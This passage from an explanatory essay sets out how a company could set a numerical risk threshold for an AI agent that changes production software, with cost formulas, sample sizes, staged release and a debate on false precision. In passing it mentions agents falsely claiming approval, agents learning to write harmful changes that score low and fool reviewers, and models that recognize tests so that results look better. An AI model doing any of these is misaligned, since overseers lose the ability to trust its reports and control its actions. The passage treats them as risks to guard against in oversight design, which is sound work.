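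Asking a person is often a better fallback than refusing, but the agent has to know when to ask. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that agents' stated confidence has come closer to their average accuracy, but their ability to tell which tasks they will fail has stagnated. An agent can therefore estimate its overall failure rate correctly and still ask for help with the wrong tasks.

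### An agent that changes production software

Suppose a company lets an agent change the software that its customers use. Each change gets a risk score based on how much code it alters, which files it affects and the results of automated tests. The size parameter is the highest score at which a change may go live without human review, and lowering it makes the agent more cautious. Given Princeton's finding, the agent's own confidence should have little weight in the score.

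The newsvendor rule gives the probability of failure above which a review is worth its cost:

$$p^*=\frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{share of faults that reviewers catch}\times\text{cost of a failure}}.$$

If a review costs €50, a serious failure costs €20,000 and reviewers catch every fault, the company should review any change with more than a 0.25% chance of serious failure.

For calibration, the company needs its own records of changes made by the same version of the agent. It should review every change at first and then watch for faults that appear later. Zhang found rates of 2%, eight times the permitted 0.25%. Those rates are for bad behavior per session rather than serious failures per change, but they are a good reason not to skip this stage. The rule applies to the riskiest change that goes live unreviewed, so the company should test changes that score just below the proposed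 threshold. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.25% of these changes have a serious fault, it needs 1,197 independent changes without one. If the agent made changes in batches of ten, with errors as correlated as those of the ten forecasters, the company would need roughly seven times as many. As Zhou and Zhu recommend, it should choose the threshold using one part of the records and confirm it on another.

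The company can make calibration much easier by limiting the damage. If it releases each change to 5% of customers first and automatically reverses any that fail, a failure costs about €1,000 instead of €20,000. The permitted probability of failure then rises to 5%, and 59 independent changes without a fault are enough to confirm that the failure rate is within that limit. This works only for faults that show up quickly and can be undone. Leaked passwords and deleted backups can't be undone, so the company should withhold the permissions that make such harm possible, or require approval every time, whatever the score.

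The manager responsible for the service should approve the threshold, because that person is accountable for both outages and delays. Someone outside the team should check the calculation. The deployment system has to enforce the threshold itself, because agents sometimes falsely claim to have approval. The agent must not be able to edit the scores or the logs.

A new version of the agent, a new permission or an unfamiliar kind of incident should send all changes back to human review until the company has new records. The company also needs a threshold for responding to ordinary failures. Without staged release, 1,000 unreviewed changes at a 0.25% failure rate would produce 2.5 failures on average, the same number of exceptions that regulators expect from an accurate bank model in a year. The company could therefore borrow the bank regulators' zones, recalibrating after five failures in 1,000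 changes and withdrawing the permission after ten. If the failure rate really is 0.25% or lower and failures are independent, the chance of reaching five is at most 11%. OpenAI made a comparable revision after incidents led it to pause an internal deployment of a long-running model. It built new tests from those incidents and found that doing better on them led to safer behavior in real use.

The cost rule, the sample sizes and the alarm rate are established mathematics, given their assumptions. The euro amounts are invented for the example, and the approval arrangement is a judgment about incentives. Three claims are conjecture: that a risk score can separate dangerous changes from safe ones, that most faults appear within a few weeks, and that the agent will not learn to write harmful changes that score low. The company can test the first by reviewing a random sample of low-scoring changes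 for as long as it uses the agent. The same sample may reveal whether the agent has learned to write harmful changes that score low, unless those changes also deceive the reviewers.

### Numerical limits and false precision

People who want numerical risk limits for AI argue that every agent already operates at some level of caution, and that stating the level lets others challenge it. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish forecasts of misbehavior before release and later compare them with the results. They could see their own 21-fold error because they had made a forecast. Similarly, ERCOT could calculate its reserve shortfall because its rule specified an amount.

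Critics reply that numbers for the most serious harms would be falsely precise. To show by counting alone that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need about 3 million independent tasks without a disaster, and a new version may replace the agent before then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A developer that has to meet a limit may also choose favorable tests, and a model that recognizes those tests could make the results look even better. A regulator might then rely on the number to approve a system that it would have rejected if it had read a frank description of what nobody knows.

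Each side is right about a different kind of harm. When a failure occurs in 2% of sessions, a developer can check a forecast within weeks, so a numerical limit is reasonable. When a harm has never occurred, the estimate depends on a model that nobody can check, so restricting what the agent can reach is safer than relying on a probability. Harms that occur about once in 100,000 replies are the hardest to classify. Williams and colleagues could measure some of them because they had about 1.3 million real conversations. An outside regulator would need similar data to enforce a limit at that level.
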